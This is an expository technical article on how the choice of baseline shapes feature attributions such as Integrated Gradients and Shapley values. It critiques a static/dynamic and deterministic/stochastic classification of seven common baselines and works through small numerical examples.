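# Static, dynamic, deterministic and stochastic baselines in feature attribution

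## What a baseline is and why attributions depend on it

A baseline is a reference input that a feature attribution method compares with the input it is explaining. Feature attribution takes one prediction of a trained machine learning model and assigns each input feature a number, its attribution, that measures how much the feature contributed to that prediction. The features might be income, credit score and the number of recently opened accounts for a model that scores loan applications, or pixels for an image classifier. Attributions can change a great deal with the baseline, and practitioners have used many kinds, including a row of zeros, an average over the training data, a blurred copy of the image and random noise. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, proposed sorting baselines by two distinctions, static against dynamic and deterministic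 against stochastic.

Feature attribution requires a baseline, a reference input to compare against, even for a model as simple as a weighted sum $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that feature $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$ only if the comparison is with an input of all zeros. Against another reference $b$, the contribution is $w_i(x_i-b_i)$. If $b$ is the average input, for instance, a feature's contribution is its weight times its difference from the average.

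Everyday explanations also rely on comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, observe that people who blame a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a similar finding from social science, that people explain things to each other by contrast. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, give the example of grading software that awards a B+, where the sensible comparison is with submissions that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all submissions. An attribution explains why the model gave this output rather than the one at the reference, so changing the reference changes what the attribution explains.

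Mamalakis and colleagues show how much attributions can depend on the baseline. They trained a neural network on climate simulations to take a map of one year's surface temperatures and estimate the global mean temperature, leaving out natural year-to-year variability. For a map of 2022, the network's output was 15.4°C. They then explained that output against four baselines.

| Baseline map | Output at the baseline | Difference to explain |
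|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | +15.4°C |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C |

Most of the credit fell on the band between 55°S and 55°N when the baseline was the map of zeros. When the baseline was 1850–1880, it fell on places such as the Himalayas, eastern Asia and the Southern Ocean, though the Himalayas had not stood out at all in the first comparison. Both results are valid, since the first concerns why the Earth is not at freezing point and the second concerns why it has warmed since the nineteenth century. Two attribution methods gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline, so the baseline mattered more than the method here. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that the methods agreed partly because the network was small and the task nearly linear.

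### From a baseline to an attribution

Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves in a straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$ and adds up the model's gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,b)=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes. The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the factor in front is the distance feature $i$ covers between them.

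The gradient at the input can miss a feature's contribution because the model may be flat there. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example whose output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature would get no credit for the rise. IG with a baseline of 0 integrates gradients along a path that includes the slope, so it assigns the feature an attribution of 1.

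The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among the players. In attribution the players are the features. A feature that has "joined" takes its value from the input, and one that has not takes its value from the baseline, a version that Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley. Write $v(S)=f(x_S;\,b_{N\setminus S})$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ have joined, out of the full set $N$ of $n$ features. Then

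$$\phi_i(x,b)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

We start with every feature at its baseline value and switch the features to their real values one at a time. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in the output when feature $i$ is switched, averaged over all possible orders.

Both methods satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs:

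$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x)-f(b)$$

The Shapley value satisfies completeness because the steps from $f(b)$ to $f(x)$ add up to $f(x) - f(b)$ in any order, so their averages do too. For IG, completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the line from $b$ to $x$. Completeness holds for every baseline, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which measures how much each neuron's activation differs from its activation on the baseline and passes those differences back through the network to the input features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, usually by replacing absent features with values from the data.

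Some attribution methods have a baseline that the user cannot set. Shrikumar and colleagues note that multiplying each feature by its gradient, a popular shortcut, amounts to comparing the input with zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) separates methods with such an implicit baseline from those where the user picks one. Users of methods with an implicit baseline may not know what the input is being compared with.

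### Missingness

Researchers often say that the baseline should represent the absence of the features, which they call missingness. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's output is close to zero, such as a black image in object recognition. The term $f(b)$ is then close to zero in the completeness equation, so we can read the attributions as shares of the prediction.

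A player in a game can simply stay out, but most models need a number for every feature, and that number may already mean something. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) illustrate the problem with blood sugar in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. Suppose a model trained on health records has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and it predicts high risk for a patient with a level of zero, which would be fatal. IG with the usual baseline of all zeros gives blood sugar an attribution of exactly zero, because the factor $x_i-b_i$ is zero whatever the value of the integral.

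The Shapley value has the same problem. If a feature already equals its baseline value, switching it from the baseline doesn't change the model's output, whatever order the features are switched in, so the feature gets zero attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this behaviour among the axioms of the field. The axiom is reasonable, since a missing feature should get no credit, but it does harm when the value that stands for "missing" is also one that a real patient can have. Similarly, in images, a black baseline leaves the black parts of a killer whale without attribution.

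Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe a real counterpart to the blood-sugar thought experiment in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. Manometry records pressure along the oesophagus, and one sign of disease is low values where normal pressure waves fail to appear. A zero baseline matches these low values, so it suppresses the attribution where the disease is. Geiger and colleagues conclude that in medicine, a near-neutral model output is not enough to show that a baseline represents missingness. They also want the baseline to be clinically plausible and close to the patient's own recording, so they generate a healthy version of that recording and use it as the baseline.

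Haug and colleagues add an example from tabular data. A pixel value of 0 is black, which may pass for missing information. But if a nominal feature, one whose values are only labels, has four categories coded 0, 1, 2 and 3, then 0 is a category like the other three and doesn't mean that anything is missing. Haug and colleagues say that a zero baseline would make the attributions meaningless. That is perhaps a little strong, since one can reasonably ask why the model gave this output and not the one for category 0, but this is unlikely to be the question anyone had in mind. The reference would also be arbitrary, because numbering the categories differently would change it without changing the data.

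Merrick and Taly argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately, as part of the question, rather than search for a neutral input. They tried this with a model that predicts loan default, on an application that scored badly enough to be rejected. Averaged over many references, the attributions for credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio were all 0.00 when the references came from all applications, and 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when they came only from accepted ones. These numbers are small, but the rejected application's score was only 0.28, and an applicant who saw the first set would conclude that income had played no part.

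The loan model is a classifier, yet its explanation still depended on what the applicant was compared with. This also bears on a suggestion by Mamalakis and colleagues that a single uninformative baseline should suffice in classification because the classes already supply the contrast. For either view, probably the most useful test is to ask, as Shrikumar and colleagues do, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

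### A running example

A model small enough to work out by hand makes the dependence easier to follow. Let

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2,\qquad x=(2,3),$$

so that the prediction is 6. One can think of an advertiser's spending as the number of clicks times the price per click, an application that Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, discuss. Suppose also that the data contain two background rows, $(0,4)$ and $(4,0)$, which can serve as baselines.

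For a general baseline $b=(b_1,b_2)$, begin with the Shapley value of feature 1. If feature 1 switches first, feature 2 is still at $b_2$ and the output moves by $(x_1-b_1)b_2$. If it switches second, feature 2 is already at $x_2$ and the output moves by $(x_1-b_1)x_2$. The average of the two is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(x_1-b_1)(x_2+b_2),\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(x_2-b_2)(x_1+b_1),$$

where the second formula is the mirror image of the first. IG gives the same result. The gradient for feature 1 is simply the current value of feature 2, which climbs or falls steadily from $b_2$ to $x_2$ along the line and so averages $\tfrac12(x_2+b_2)$.

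The two methods agree here because of the function in the example. Sun and Sundararajan proved that they coincide when the function is a sum of products in which no variable has a power above one, plus any functions of single variables, but not in general for other functions. For example, they differ on the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1,x_2)$. With input $(1,3)$ and a zero baseline, IG gives the whole change of 1 to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because neither can raise the minimum until the other has switched from its baseline value to its input value. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. For the product, IG and the Shapley value give the same attributions, so any change in them must come from the baseline.

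For the zero baseline, $b=(0,0)$, the formulas give

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\cdot2\cdot3=3,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\cdot3\cdot2=3.$$

The attributions are $(3,3)$, and they add up to $6-0$ as completeness requires. The features share the credit equally even though one is 2 and the other 3, because raising only the clicks or only the price from the zero baseline leaves the cost at zero.

Sarpong and Commey use the same product at the input $(1,1)$ to show how easily such a split can shift. A zero baseline gives $(½,½)$, while the baseline $(1,0)$ gives $(0,1)$ because the first feature has the same value in the input and the baseline. In the running example, the output is 0 at both background rows and at $(0,0)$. The total to divide is therefore 6 for each of these three baselines, and only its division between the two features can change.

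The zero baseline is the same for every input. A program can instead recompute the baseline for each input, for example by blurring the image it is explaining. It can also draw the baseline at random, from noise or from the rows of the training data.

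## The two definitions and how they sort seven common baselines

Whether a baseline changes with the input and whether it changes when someone runs the program again are separate matters, and Haug and colleagues give each its own definition. Both apply to a baseline method, the rule or program that produces a baseline for a given input. Write $B(x)$ for the baseline that the method $B$ produces for the input $x$. Definition 1 compares the baselines of two inputs, $x$ and $z$:

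$$\text{static: } B(x)=B(z)\ \text{ for all } x,z\qquad\qquad \text{dynamic: } B(x)\neq B(z)\ \text{ for at least one pair } x,z$$

Definition 2 compares two runs on one input, where the first run produces $B^1(x)$ and the second produces $B^2(x)$:

$$\text{deterministic: } \Pr\bigl(B^1(x)=B^2(x)\bigr)=1\qquad\qquad \text{stochastic: } \Pr\bigl(B^1(x)=B^2(x)\bigr)<1$$

A static method gives every input the same baseline, and a deterministic method gives a particular input the same baseline every time. All four combinations are possible. A program that always returns a black image is static and deterministic, and one that returns the photographic negative of its input is dynamic and deterministic. A program that adds fresh random noise to each input is dynamic and stochastic. A program that picks one training image at random when it starts and uses it for every input is static and stochastic,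 because the image may change the next time the program starts.

*GANMEX* (2020), which proposes generating baselines with a neural network, had already contrasted "static" baselines such as all zeros with non-static ones such as blurred images. Haug and colleagues added explicit definitions and the second distinction because they knew of no generally accepted scheme for comparing baselines. They sorted seven common baselines as follows.

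| Baseline | Static or dynamic | Deterministic or stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | static | deterministic |
| Maximum distance | dynamic | deterministic |
| Blurred | dynamic | stochastic |
| Gaussian | dynamic | stochastic |
| Uniform | dynamic | stochastic |
| Expectation | static | stochastic |
| Neutral | static | deterministic |

### How each baseline is built

A constant baseline is a value that the user sets once, most often a row of zeros. Capital One's *Module ablation.distributions*, open code that implements most of these baselines, also offers the mean or median of each feature. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) point out that the zeros and the means are the same row once the data is standardised, because standardising rescales each feature to have a mean of zero.

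"Constant" must mean constant across inputs, not across features. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) describes a "black" baseline that sets every value to the minimum of the current input. Each baseline is a single flat colour, but the colour can differ between images, so this method is dynamic.

Izzo and colleagues also proposed the neutral baseline, an input for which the model's output equals the decision threshold, such as a predicted probability of default of 0.5. Many inputs can meet that condition, so they add a rule to narrow them down. Haug and colleagues call this baseline static and deterministic as long as the decision boundary does not shift. Retraining the model can therefore change the neutral baseline, but not a baseline of all zeros.

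The name "maximum distance" refers to two different baselines. Both use the L1 distance, the sum over all features of the absolute difference between two inputs. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses the image farthest from the input within the valid pixel range. Each pixel adds its own term to the sum, so every pixel in the farthest image is at whichever end of the range is farther from its original value. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.3 becomes 1 and a pixel of 0.8 becomes 0. The result is a stark negative of the original image and, according to the article, still contains a lot of information about it.

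Haug and colleagues and Izzo and colleagues both cite that article, but they describe the maximum distance baseline as the farthest *observation*, which would be a row that occurs in the data. The article's version moves every pixel to the far end of its range, so no pixel can equal its baseline value and automatically get zero attribution. This property motivated the original baseline, but the farthest observation can lack it. A row can be the farthest from the input in total and still match it on several features, which then get zero attribution.

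Capital One's version uses the first meaning, with the valid range taken from the data. Its code picks the minimum or maximum of each feature separately, so the resulting combination of values may not occur in any row. The documentation describes this baseline as the "furthest valid data sample", which sounds like the second meaning.

The running example, the product $x_1x_2$ at the input $(2,3)$, shows that the choice can matter a great deal. The distances to the background rows $(0,4)$ and $(4,0)$ are $2+1=3$ and $2+3=5$, so the farthest observation is $(4,0)$, and the attributions are

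$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2-4)(3+0)=-3,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(3-0)(2+4)=9.$$

If we instead move each feature to the far end of its range, the second feature goes from 3 to 0. The first feature is at 2, halfway between 0 and 4, so both ends are equally far. Capital One's code breaks such ties by using the minimum, which makes the baseline $(0,0)$ and the attributions $(3,3)$. The first feature's attribution has therefore changed sign. Ties cannot occur for pixels coded from 0 to 255, which have no middle value, but they would be common for ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Breaking ties at random would make this baseline stochastic, so it is deterministic only under a fixed rule for ties.

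The farthest-observation version also shows that a method can be dynamic even when most inputs share a baseline. Suppose a data set has one feature with the values 0, 1, 2 and 100. The farthest value from each of the first three is 100, and the farthest from 100 is 0. The first three inputs share a baseline, but the method is dynamic because Definition 1 requires only one pair of inputs with different baselines.

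Blurring comes from work on deleting parts of an image. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) looked for the smallest region whose removal makes a classifier's score drop sharply. They considered replacing the region with an average colour, random noise or a blurred version of itself, and used the blur for most of their pictures. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with weights that shrink with distance along a bell curve. Blurring the whole image gives a baseline that keeps the broad layout but loses the detail. One drawback is that a pixel similar to its neighbours hardly changes when blurred, so it gets little attribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes the resulting bias towards fine detail.

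For the Gaussian baseline, the program draws each feature at random from a bell curve centred on that feature's value in the input. The user chooses the curve's width $\sigma$. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* truncates the curve to the valid pixel range and notes that the result approaches uniform noise as $\sigma$ grows. Capital One instead clips the values, so any draw above the maximum becomes the maximum and any draw below the minimum becomes the minimum. With a very large $\sigma$, almost every draw falls outside the range, about half on each side, so the baseline approaches a random mixture of the two extreme values rather than uniform noise. Two programs can therefore use the same $\sigma$ for a "Gaussian" baseline and draw from quite different distributions.

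Gaussian noise can also be drawn independently of the input. Fong and Vedaldi's noise option draws every pixel's replacement from the same distribution, whatever the pixel's original value. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* likewise mentions both substituting noise for the input and adding noise to it. Only added noise produces a baseline that resembles the input.

The uniform baseline draws each feature at random from its valid range. Every value in the range is equally likely, regardless of the feature's value in the input.

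The expectation baseline comes from Lundberg and Lee. When only the features in a set $S$ are present, they take the model's output to be its average over data that agree with the input on those features, and then simplify this average in two steps. With $X$ for a random row of data and $N$ for the full set of features,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{N\setminus S})\bigr]\;\approx\;f\bigl(x_S,\,\mathbb{E}[X_{N\setminus S}]\bigr).$$

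The first step assumes that the features are independent, fills in the absent ones from many data rows, and averages the outputs. The second step assumes that the model is linear and fills in the absent features once, with their means. In the running example, the middle expression uses both background rows, $(0,4)$ and $(4,0)$, as baselines, and the last expression uses only their mean, $(2,2)$. Izzo and colleagues note that the computation needed to average over many baselines grows in proportion to their number.

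Haug and colleagues describe the expectation baseline as a function of the expectation of a reference sample, a description that could fit either version. They call the baseline stochastic because the reference sample is usually drawn at random from the training data. When a method uses many rows at once, $B(x)$ in their definitions has to stand for the whole set of rows, and two baselines are equal if their sets are equal.

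### Blurring involves no randomness

Haug and colleagues list the blurred baseline as stochastic. The argument against that label is not theirs, though it uses only their Definition 2. For an image $x$ with value $x(v)$ at position $v$, a blur of fixed width $\sigma$ gives the baseline

$$b(u)=\int g_\sigma(v-u)\,x(v)\,dv,$$

where $g_\sigma$ is the bell curve of weights. Everything on the right is either fixed in advance or part of the input. Two runs on the same image give the same baseline with probability 1, so the method is deterministic. Fong and Vedaldi's formulas for their three kinds of deletion support this reading, since only the noise option contains a random term. Their method does use randomness elsewhere, by shifting the mask a few pixels at random so that the explanation doesn't rely on its exact position, but this is part of the search for the mask and not of the blur.

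The version for tabular data does involve randomness. Blurring depends on which features are neighbours, but the columns of a table usually have no natural order. Haug and colleagues therefore blurred each row under 1,000 different orderings of the features and averaged the results. If the program chooses the orderings at random, a second run will give a slightly different average. This may be why they called the baseline stochastic. However, they also describe the Gaussian baseline as "similar to the blurred baseline" in that it introduces noise, which suggests that they thought of blurring itself as a kind of noise.

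We can work out what this average approaches as the number of orderings grows. Take a row with $d$ features, put them in some order and apply the blur. Each feature keeps a share of its own value, and its neighbours supply the rest. Let $w$ be the share that a feature keeps, averaged over all positions in the row, since the share can differ near the two ends. Now average over every possible ordering, after returning each blurred value to its own feature. Each of the other features is next to feature $i$ equally often, two places away equally often, and so on. They must therefore divide the remaining weight $1-w$ equally:

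$$b_i=w\,x_i+(1-w)\,\frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{j\neq i}x_j .$$

The baseline for a feature is thus a mixture of its own value and the mean of the other features. Let $\bar x$ be the mean of the whole row. The other features add up to $d\bar x-x_i$, and substituting this gives the difference between the input and the baseline:

$$x_i-b_i=(1-w)\,\frac{d}{d-1}\,(x_i-\bar x).$$

So each feature's difference from the baseline is its difference from the row's own mean multiplied by a factor that is the same for every feature.

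The row $(3,-1,-2)$ with $w=0.4$ is an easy check, because its mean is zero.

| Feature | Value | Mean of the other two | Baseline | Value minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −0.2 | −1.8 |

The differences in the last column are 0.9 times the original values, which matches the formula ($0.6\times\tfrac32=0.9$). A linear model's attributions are its weights times these differences, so every attribution is 0.9 times what a zero baseline would give, and the features have the same order of importance.

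This depends on the row having a mean of zero. Adding 2 to every value gives the row $(5,1,0)$. The differences from the blurred baseline are still $2.7$, $-0.9$ and $-1.8$, but the differences from a zero baseline are now $5$, $1$ and $0$. In a linear model with equal weights, the third feature's attribution would be larger in magnitude than the second's with the blurred baseline, and smaller with the zero baseline.

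Haug and colleagues found that the constant and blurred baselines performed almost identically in their tests, and explained this by the fact that a stronger blur makes the values in a row more alike. The formula suggests that the blur needn't be strong. For a linear model, any $w$ below 1 gives the same ranking, because $w$ only changes the common factor. The match with the constant baseline depends on whether the mean of each row is close to zero. Haug and colleagues had standardised the continuous features, which makes the mean of each *column* zero, and in a row with many weakly related features the values would then tend to cancel out. Their models were not linear, so this is only a plausible explanation. The formula does show that averaging over orderings removes the effect of which features are neighbours, which is most of what distinguishes a blur.

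Capital One's code has both versions. The plain blur does not call a random number generator, though the library groups it with the noise and sampling methods. The version with 1,000 random orderings differs from the derivation because it averages the blurred columns without returning them to their original places. Each column then holds a different feature in each ordering, so for a row processed alone, every column approaches the row's mean. The row $(5,1,0)$ would get the baseline $(2,2,2)$ and the differences $3$, $-1$ and $-2$. These are again proportional to $2.7$, $-0.9$ and $-1.8$, so a linear model would rank the features as before.

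The same code calls a filter that smooths a table across neighbouring rows as well as neighbouring columns if the user gives it a single width. The baseline for one customer then depends on which other customers are next to them in the table. Neither definition allows for this, since both treat the baseline as something a method produces from one input.

### Why uniform noise is dynamic and the expectation baseline is static

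Haug and colleagues list the uniform baseline as dynamic and the expectation baseline as static, although each uses a distribution that is the same for every input. Their labels make sense only if the program draws new uniform noise for each input but draws one reference sample and uses it for all of them. Neither definition mentions whether inputs share a draw.

A method that draws afresh for each input from a continuous distribution can never be static under Definition 1. In a continuous distribution, such as uniform noise on an interval, any particular value has probability zero. Suppose the program has already drawn a baseline for the input $z$, and call it $c$. The baseline for $x$ comes from a separate draw, so the probability that it equals $c$ is zero. This holds whatever $c$ is, so

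$$\Pr\bigl(B(x)=B(z)\bigr)=0\qquad\text{for any two different inputs } x \text{ and } z.$$

The two inputs get different baselines with probability 1, even though the method uses neither input to choose a baseline.

For methods of this kind the two definitions turn out to test the same thing. Definition 1 compares a draw for $x$ with a draw for $z$, and Definition 2 compares two draws for $x$. If the distribution does not depend on the input and every draw is fresh, both comparisons involve two independent draws from one distribution, and therefore

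$$\Pr\bigl(B(x)=B(z)\bigr)=\Pr\bigl(B^1(x)=B^2(x)\bigr).$$

If this probability is 1, the method is static and deterministic. If it is less than 1, the method is stochastic, and different inputs can get different baselines. The static/dynamic and deterministic/stochastic distinctions are therefore not independent, because a method can be both static and stochastic only if it uses the same random draw for every input.

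When a program draws whole rows from a finite data set, two inputs can get the same row by chance. For a given pair of inputs, this happens on average once in 1,000 runs if there are 1,000 equally likely rows, and in half of runs with the two background rows of the running example. If the symbols of Definition 1 are read literally, the same program would be static on some runs and dynamic on others. Haug and colleagues' explanation in words works better here, because they write that a dynamic method "may provide different values", which is true of the program on every run.

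The widely used SHAP library draws baselines in both ways. The user supplies a background data set when creating a KernelExplainer, which then uses the same data for every input. If that data set is a single row of zeros, the baseline is constant. Another explainer, SamplingExplainer, can take the whole training set as background because, according to the SHAP documentation, it only samples from that set.

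GradientShap, a method in the PyTorch attribution library Captum, picks new random baselines for each input. The user supplies a collection of baselines, and the program makes several copies of each input, five by default, and picks a random baseline for each copy. The documentation's example has three images and a collection of 20 noise images, so the program makes 15 separate picks. A setting in another part of Captum's code, `draw_baseline_from_distrib`, controls whether these random picks happen. The same 20 baselines can therefore serve as a common reference or as a pool from which each image gets its own selection.

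Even the label "stochastic" can depend on a default setting. One component of the SHAP library keeps a sample of 100 background rows by default if it is given more. SHAP's sampling function has a default random seed of 0, so a second run on the same data would select the same 100 rows, and the expectation baseline would be deterministic under Definition 2. It would also be deterministic if the data set were small enough to use in full.

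If Definition 1 compared distributions, a method would be static when every input had the same baseline distribution. This might save the original scheme, because the uniform baseline would become static, like the expectation baseline, and the two axes would be independent. But "static" would no longer guarantee that two inputs have the same reference. Under the uniform baseline, for example, the attributions of two loan applicants might be computed against different sets of random numbers.

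### Three questions in place of two

It seems better to separate the properties that the two definitions combine. A baseline distribution is the probability distribution from which a method draws its baseline for an input, and a fixed baseline is the special case where all the probability lies on one point. Sarpong and Commey treat the two in a similar way in their survey, where a single reference is the deterministic limit of a reference distribution. With this in mind, we can ask three questions about any baseline method:

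1. Does the baseline distribution depend on the input?
2. Is it a single point?
3. If it isn't, do all inputs share a draw?

Haug and colleagues' labels follow from the answers to these questions, though the questions are not part of their taxonomy. A method is deterministic if its distribution is a single point for every input. It is static if its distribution does not depend on the input and either is a single point or supplies one draw that all inputs share. The table sorts the seven baselines again, with separate rows for the two kinds of blur.

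| Baseline | Depends on the input? | Single point? | Shared draw? | Change from the original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | no | yes | nothing to draw | none |
| Neutral | no | yes | nothing to draw | none |
| Maximum distance | yes | yes, given a fixed rule for ties | nothing to draw | none |
| Blurred, fixed kernel | yes | yes | nothing to draw | deterministic, not stochastic |
| Blurred, averaged over random orderings | yes | no | yes, if all rows use the same orderings | none |
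| Gaussian, centred on the input | yes | no | usually not | none |
| Uniform | no | no | usually not | static if inputs share a draw |
| Expectation, from a random sample | no | no | usually | dynamic if each input gets its own sample |

The uniform and expectation baselines now differ only in the third answer, which a user can change without changing the distribution. For example, the uniform baseline becomes static if the user draws one image of uniform noise and keeps it for the whole analysis, and the expectation baseline becomes dynamic if the user draws a new reference sample for each input.

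When the distribution depends on the input, inputs can still share the random part of the baseline. Capital One's averaged blur, for example, applies one set of random orderings to every row in a table, so the baselines differ only because the rows do. A program could do the same with a Gaussian baseline by drawing one noise vector $\varepsilon$ and using $b = x+\varepsilon$ as the baseline for every input $x$. If no value needs truncating, the difference $x-b$ is then $-\varepsilon$ for all inputs. This method is dynamic under Definition 1, even though every input is the same distance from its baseline.

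Sharing can also be partial. Capital One's code includes a baseline called `opposite_class`, which compares an input with training rows from classes other than the one the model predicted. The program draws one random sample for each predicted class and uses it for every input with that prediction. Two rejected loan applicants would therefore have the same reference rows, but an accepted applicant would have different ones. The label "dynamic and stochastic" fits both this baseline and Gaussian noise, where no two applicants share a reference. The third question separates them, because its answer for `opposite_class` is "yes, within each class".

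*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests twelve baselines for image classifiers. They still include zero, blur, Gaussian noise and uniform noise, along with newer ones such as a random colour, a shuffled version of the pixels and the mean of each colour channel. The distribution of a random colour need not depend on the image, so this baseline can be static, but only if all images share the colour. Shuffling pixels keeps the image's own colours, so the distribution does depend on the image, whether or not all images share the same shuffle. The channel mean is a single point in any case, but its name doesn't specify whether the mean is over one image, which makes it dynamic, or over the training data, which makes it static.

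## Static or dynamic: one reference for all inputs, or one for each

A static baseline makes it possible to compare one input's attributions with another's. Take two inputs $x$ and $y$ with baselines $b_x$ and $b_y$. By completeness, the totals of their attributions differ by

$$\sum_i\phi_i(x)-\sum_i\phi_i(y)=\bigl[f(x)-f(y)\bigr]-\bigl[f(b_x)-f(b_y)\bigr].$$

Under a static baseline, two inputs share the same reference, so their attribution totals differ by exactly as much as their predictions do. Under a dynamic baseline, the difference between the totals also depends on the model's outputs at the two baselines. Suppose a model predicts default risks of 0.8 and 0.6 for two loan applicants, and its outputs at their baselines are 0.5 and 0.1. The totals are then 0.3 and 0.5, so the applicant with the lower predicted risk has the larger total. Both totals are correct, but they are measured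 from different baselines.

A background sample can serve here instead of a single row, provided that all inputs share it. The average output over the sample then replaces $f(b)$ and is the same for every input.

Attributions to individual features may not be comparable across inputs even when their totals are equal. In the running example, the product $x_1x_2$, the inputs $x=(2,3)$ and $y=(3,2)$ both have an output of 6. A zero baseline gives both inputs attributions of $(3,3)$. If we instead use the farther of the two background rows as each input's baseline, $x$ gets the baseline $(4,0)$ and $y$ gets $(0,4)$, and the attributions are $(-3,9)$ for $x$ and $(9,-3)$ for $y$. The totals still match because the output is 0 at both rows, but the first feature's attribution is $-3$ for $x$ and $9$ for $y$.

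We can split that change of 12 into two parts. If $y$ had kept the baseline of $x$, its attributions would have been

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(3-4)(2+0)=-1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(2-0)(3+4)=7.$$

So the first feature's attribution rises by 2, from $-3$ to $-1$, because the input changed, and by another 10, to $9$, because the baseline changed. Someone who saw only $-3$ and $9$ would probably think the change in input caused the whole difference.

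For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the corresponding formula is

$$\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(y)=w_i(x_i-y_i)-w_i(b_{x,i}-b_{y,i}).$$

The second term is zero under a static baseline, and the rest does not depend on which static baseline is used. In a linear model, changing the baseline therefore moves every input's attribution for a feature by the same amount. This is not true of non-linear models. For the product, $x$ and $y$ have identical attributions against $(0,0)$ but not against $(4,0)$. A static baseline compares all inputs with the same reference, but someone still has to choose that reference.

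The problem also affects feature rankings, which analysts often compute by averaging the absolute values of attributions over many inputs. If we add a third feature to the example, so that the model is $x_1x_2+x_3$, and $x_3$ is 4 in both inputs and 0 in every baseline, its attribution is always 4. The average absolute attributions are $(3,3,4)$ with the zero baseline and $(6,6,4)$ with the farthest rows, so changing only the baseline moves the third feature from first to last. Averaging the signed attributions would give $(3,3,4)$ in both cases, but with the farthest rows each 3 is the average of $-3$ and $9$, and neither input has an attribution of 3.

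### What a fixed reference misses

The main complaint about static baselines is that the explanation misses features whose values match the baseline, as with the killer whale's black parts. With a single static baseline, it misses the same value in every input. Changing the baseline's colour does not help. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* lets the reader pick any colour as the baseline for a photograph, and the parts of the object with that colour disappear from the explanation.

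Integrated Gradients (IG) also scales down the attribution of values near the baseline. With a black baseline, a pixel with value 0.05 needs an average gradient ten times as large as a pixel with value 0.5 to get the same attribution. Sarpong and Commey describe this as confusing "important to the model" with "not equal to zero".

Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, looked for the same effect in other baselines, using artificially corrupted photographs. With a black baseline, IG missed dark parts of objects, such as a boat's hull, when the brightness or saturation changed. With a blurred baseline it failed on blurred photographs, and with a noisy baseline it gave neighbouring pixels of one object very different scores. They conclude that using a black, blurred or noisy baseline adds the assumption that dark, smooth or noisy features, respectively,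 do not matter, which may not be true for the model.

Choi and colleagues call all three baselines "static" because each follows a fixed recipe that ignores the model. Under the definitions of Haug and colleagues, however, a blurred baseline is dynamic because it changes with the input. It is still blind to smooth regions, so making a baseline depend on the input is not enough to prevent blindness.

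A static baseline can also be a background sample shared by all inputs. This usually avoids zero attributions, because a feature that matches one row tends to differ from others. In the running example, averaging over both background rows gives $(2,4)$ for $x$ and $(4,2)$ for $y$, which are comparable and have no zeros. But in a linear model, the average attribution is $w_i$ times the feature's distance from the sample mean, so a feature at the mean still gets zero.

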